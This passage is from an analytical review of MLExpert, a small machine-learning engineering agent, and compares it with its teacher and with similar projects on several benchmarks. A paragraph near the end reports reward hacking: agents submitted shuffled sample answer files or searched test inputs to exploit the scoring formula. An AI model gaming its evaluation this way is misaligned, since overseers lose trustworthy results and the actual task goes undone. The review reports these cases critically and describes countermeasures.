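Medals can be easier to win today than they were for the original entrants. For example, MLExpert used pretrained audio networks that did not exist at the time of the 2013 bird competition.

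### Scientific tasks and algorithm design

*NatureBench* (2026) is a set of 90 tasks built from papers in Nature-family journals. The agent gets a paper's data and problem without its method, and tries to equal or beat the published result. With $m$ for the agent's score and $m_{\text{pub}}$ for the published one, the gap is

$$g = \pm\frac{m - m_{\text{pub}}}{|m_{\text{pub}}|}$$

where the sign makes improvements positive. An agent matches the paper if $g$ is at least 0 and surpasses it if $g$ is above 0.1. If the published accuracy is 0.80, the agent has to exceed 0.88. If it is 0.95, no agent can surpass it. When a task covers several data sets, $g$ is the average, so one large gain can outweigh small losses. Gaps of 0.5, −0.05 and −0.05 average 0.13 and count as surpassing the paper.

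Du and colleagues ran MLExpert once on NatureBench Lite, giving it four hours per task. Yang, Jiang and colleagues had chosen this ten-task subset to test another small machine-learning agent (*Frontis-MA1*, 2026).

| Model | Matched | Surpassed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 0 |
| MLExpert | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (main teacher) | 10 | 7 |

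MLExpert did much better than its base model, but it failed to match the published result on three tasks, while GPT-5.5 failed on none. MLExpert surpassed the published result on as many tasks as GLM-5.3 did, and on one more than GPT-5.5. There were only ten tasks, so differences of one or two mean little.

In another test, closer to AI research, the agent writes a program that controls how GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answers AIME problems, including how to prompt it, check its answers and combine them. The program may call the model up to ten times per problem. Each agent developed one program on the 2025 contest, and the team then tested it on 90 problems from 2023, 2024 and 2026.

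| Author of the program | Accuracy | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (one question, one answer) | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| None (most common of five answers) | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.3 | 5.7 |
| MLExpert after imitation | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| MLExpert | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.1 | 9.4 |

Imitation again contributed most of the gain, and the imitation-trained model's program used far fewer resources than the other good programs. MLExpert, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 are too close to rank, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points and each agent produced only one final program.

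The weakest results come from *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm-design benchmark in which an agent must improve one component of a machine-learning method, such as a loss function, while everything else stays fixed. An agent scores 0 for matching the worst of several published methods and 0.5 for matching the best. If accuracy can reach 100 percent and the published methods score from 60 to 80, an agent that reaches 90 gets 0.75. The benchmark combines scores from different settings using a geometric mean, so an agent that scores 0.8 in one setting and 0.2 in another gets 0.4.

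On 12 tasks from the benchmark's Lite version, MLExpert averaged 0.425 and its base model 0.322. Four tasks account for 87 percent of the improvement, and the average gain on the other eight was 0.02. MLExpert still scored below the best published method on each of those four tasks. The benchmark normally gives the agent the published methods' code, and copying the best method would score about 0.5 if that method were best in every setting. MLExpert scored above 0.5 on three tasks, and the base model had done so on two of them. Training therefore brought MLExpert closer to the published methods but seldom past them.

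### The teacher's own scores

The main tables in *MLExpert* leave out the teacher, GLM-5.2, although a distillation study would normally compare the student with its teacher. They do include GLM-5.3, a later model from the same developer. The *Frontis-MA1* team tested GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks.

On MLE-Bench Lite, GLM-5.2 won medals on 59.1 percent of tasks with Claude Code, and on 62.1 and 66.7 percent with two versions of the Frontis search software. MLExpert scored 62.1 percent after imitation, about the same as its teacher, and 69.7 percent with Claude Code after practice. MLExpert may have surpassed GLM-5.2, its main teacher, although GLM-5.2's Claude Code score comes from one run. The hardware also differed, as Frontis ran its software on a gaming GPU limited to 12 gigabytes of memory, while MLExpert had an H200.

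A student can beat its teacher this way because it trains only on the teacher's better runs and then practices. On NatureBench Lite, however, the teacher, GLM-5.2, did better. It matched all ten papers and surpassed seven, while MLExpert matched seven and surpassed five, or about 70 percent of the teacher's score on each measure. Du and colleagues took two other models' results from the table that contains these GLM-5.2 scores, but left out GLM-5.2's.

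Reward-based training may explain the difference between the two benchmarks. The rewards are defined in terms of medals, so MLExpert probably received this training only on Kaggle-style tasks, and imitation was its only preparation for the scientific ones. Ten tasks are too few to confirm this.

### Knowledge and general skills after training

Du and colleagues report no test of factual recall, general reasoning or instruction following after training. Evidence from a similar model, Agents-A1, suggests that this omission matters. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), also from the Shanghai laboratory, describes how Agents-A1 was trained from the earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model first learned to imitate about 100,000 trajectories, averaging 45,000 tokens, on search, coding, science and other tasks. It then went through on-policy distillation, with specialist versions of the same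 model as teachers.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 47.4 | 41.6 | 47.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 70.2 | 68.7 | 80.6 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 59.0 | 58.3 | 60.2 |
| MLE-Bench Lite | 24.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 |

Imitation raised the medal rate by 15 points but lowered the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by 6. The Agents-A1 team attributes the lower score to a conflict between the long reasoning that exam questions need and the short reasoning that agents need between tool calls. On-policy distillation reversed the drop.

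MLExpert had no such repair stage. During practice, a penalty kept it close to a fixed copy of itself, but that copy was the imitation-trained model, which would already have lost any general skills lost during imitation. MLExpert may have kept its general skills anyway, but without scores for them, a developer can't tell whether it gained engineering skills in addition to its general ones or at their expense.

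Smaller models also tend to recall fewer obscure facts. On Li's fitted line of factual recall against model size, a model with 35 billion parameters scores about 49 percent and one with 2.8 trillion about 79 percent. Individual models fall above or below that line, but R1's students learned almost no new facts from their teacher's text, and MLExpert's trajectories are unlikely to have taught it many.

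### Other small models trained for the same work

*Frontis-MA1* is the closest comparison because its main model started from the same base as MLExpert. It divides the work differently, with a separate search program that keeps a population of solutions and decides what to do next, while the model drafts a solution, improves one, debugs one or combines two. The model imitated 26,259 examples, mostly from the larger GLM-4.7, and then practiced the same four operations with reinforcement learning.

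Each practice group contains 16 attempts at one task. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the weight in training is roughly

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r_j} \text{ over the other attempts}} - 1$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training favors the best attempt. For four attempts with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and $\beta = 4$, the weights are about 9.4, −0.6, −0.6 and −1.0. Only the best attempt is reinforced. This suits a search that tries many solutions and submits one, since an occasional excellent attempt is worth more to it than a steady supply of average ones.

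| Model | Before training | After imitation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 24.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| Frontis-MA1 | 39.4 | not reported | 60.6 |
| MLExpert | 37.9 | 62.1 | 72.7 |

Frontis-MA1 reached 71.2 percent with a stronger version of its search program (standard deviation 8.6 points across three runs). It also outscored its main teacher, GLM-4.7, which reached 51.5 percent with the standard program. The search program mattered about as much as training. On NatureBench Lite, the untrained base model matched two papers with an older search program and five with the new one, and training raised that to seven.

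Agents-A1 finished far behind, and its team attributed the gap with trillion-parameter models to difficulty keeping a stable goal and remembering past decisions over many experiments. MLExpert's results four months later indicate that training can close much of that gap without increasing model size, although MLExpert also had a better base model. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a same-size successor to Agents-A1, released by the same developers in October 2026, with added training in coordinating parallel subtasks and checking its own work.

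Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, had gone further without a teacher. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 12 Kaggle tasks using only reinforcement learning. It got the best result on 8 of them, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were only prompted.

The study shows only that training can fit a small model to one competition. It trained a separate copy of the model for each task, which took one to three days on eight GPUs, and rewarded each copy with its score on that task's test data. It then reported the best of 128 attempts, and it included only tasks on which the untrained model could produce at least one valid solution. MLExpert and Frontis-MA1, by contrast, had to apply what they learned to competitions outside their training sets.

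It also identified a bias toward fast scripts that may affect later work. If an agent is equally likely to write a one-minute script and a thirty-minute one, training over a fixed period collects about thirty times as many results from the fast script, so the agent learns to favor quick, mediocre solutions. On one text-classification task, it settled on a simple model that ran in under a second. Yang and colleagues corrected this by weighting each result by its running time. MLExpert's training gives every window equal weight, so it may have some of the same bias.

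All four projects found that training a small model on machine-learning tasks improves it greatly, but they differ on how much it can improve through practice without a teacher. One plausible reason, which *Frontis-MA1* bases on earlier work, is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it can already do, while a teacher can show it things it would never try.

### What quick scores leave out

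In all of these projects, as in OpenAI's tests, a person has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Of the 5,758 training tasks Frontis built, 87 percent are classification or regression, which means predicting a category or a number. Little of the work involves language models.

A model can practice on such tasks because the score arrives within minutes or hours. Each of MLExpert's training updates uses 32 windows. If each window ran one experiment that took an hour on one GPU, an update would need 32 GPU hours. With week-long experiments, it would need 5,376. Training this way on many week-long experiments would be impractical, and training on year-long research programs would be even more so.

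A model trained on an automatic score can also learn to exploit the score instead of doing the task. Early Frontis models learned to submit a shuffled copy of the sample answer file that comes with a competition. The team added a language model that checks each program for such tricks before it runs. In one task, Yang and colleagues found that their agent had stopped training models and was searching the test inputs for phrases that suited the scoring formula. Other people can notice such tricks in a competition because the goal is fixed, but a researcher who chooses both the question and the measure has to notice them alone.

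*Frontis-MA1* acknowledges that its system is better at improving a solution than at telling which ideas are worth pursuing. *MLS-Bench* found the same weakness in the frontier models of spring 2026, which were better at tuning known methods than at inventing new ones. More computation or context did not fix this. Human experts reviewing their solutions found few new mechanisms, and these were often weakly justified. If the teacher lacks a skill, a student's weakness in it is not a loss from distillation.

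A model could in principle learn to choose research questions by imitation, if the teacher chooses them well and the developer can tell its good choices from its bad ones. Du and colleagues could discard poor runs and cut off bad endings because every submission had a place on a leaderboard. Research questions have no comparable score, and it may take years to learn whether one was worth asking.
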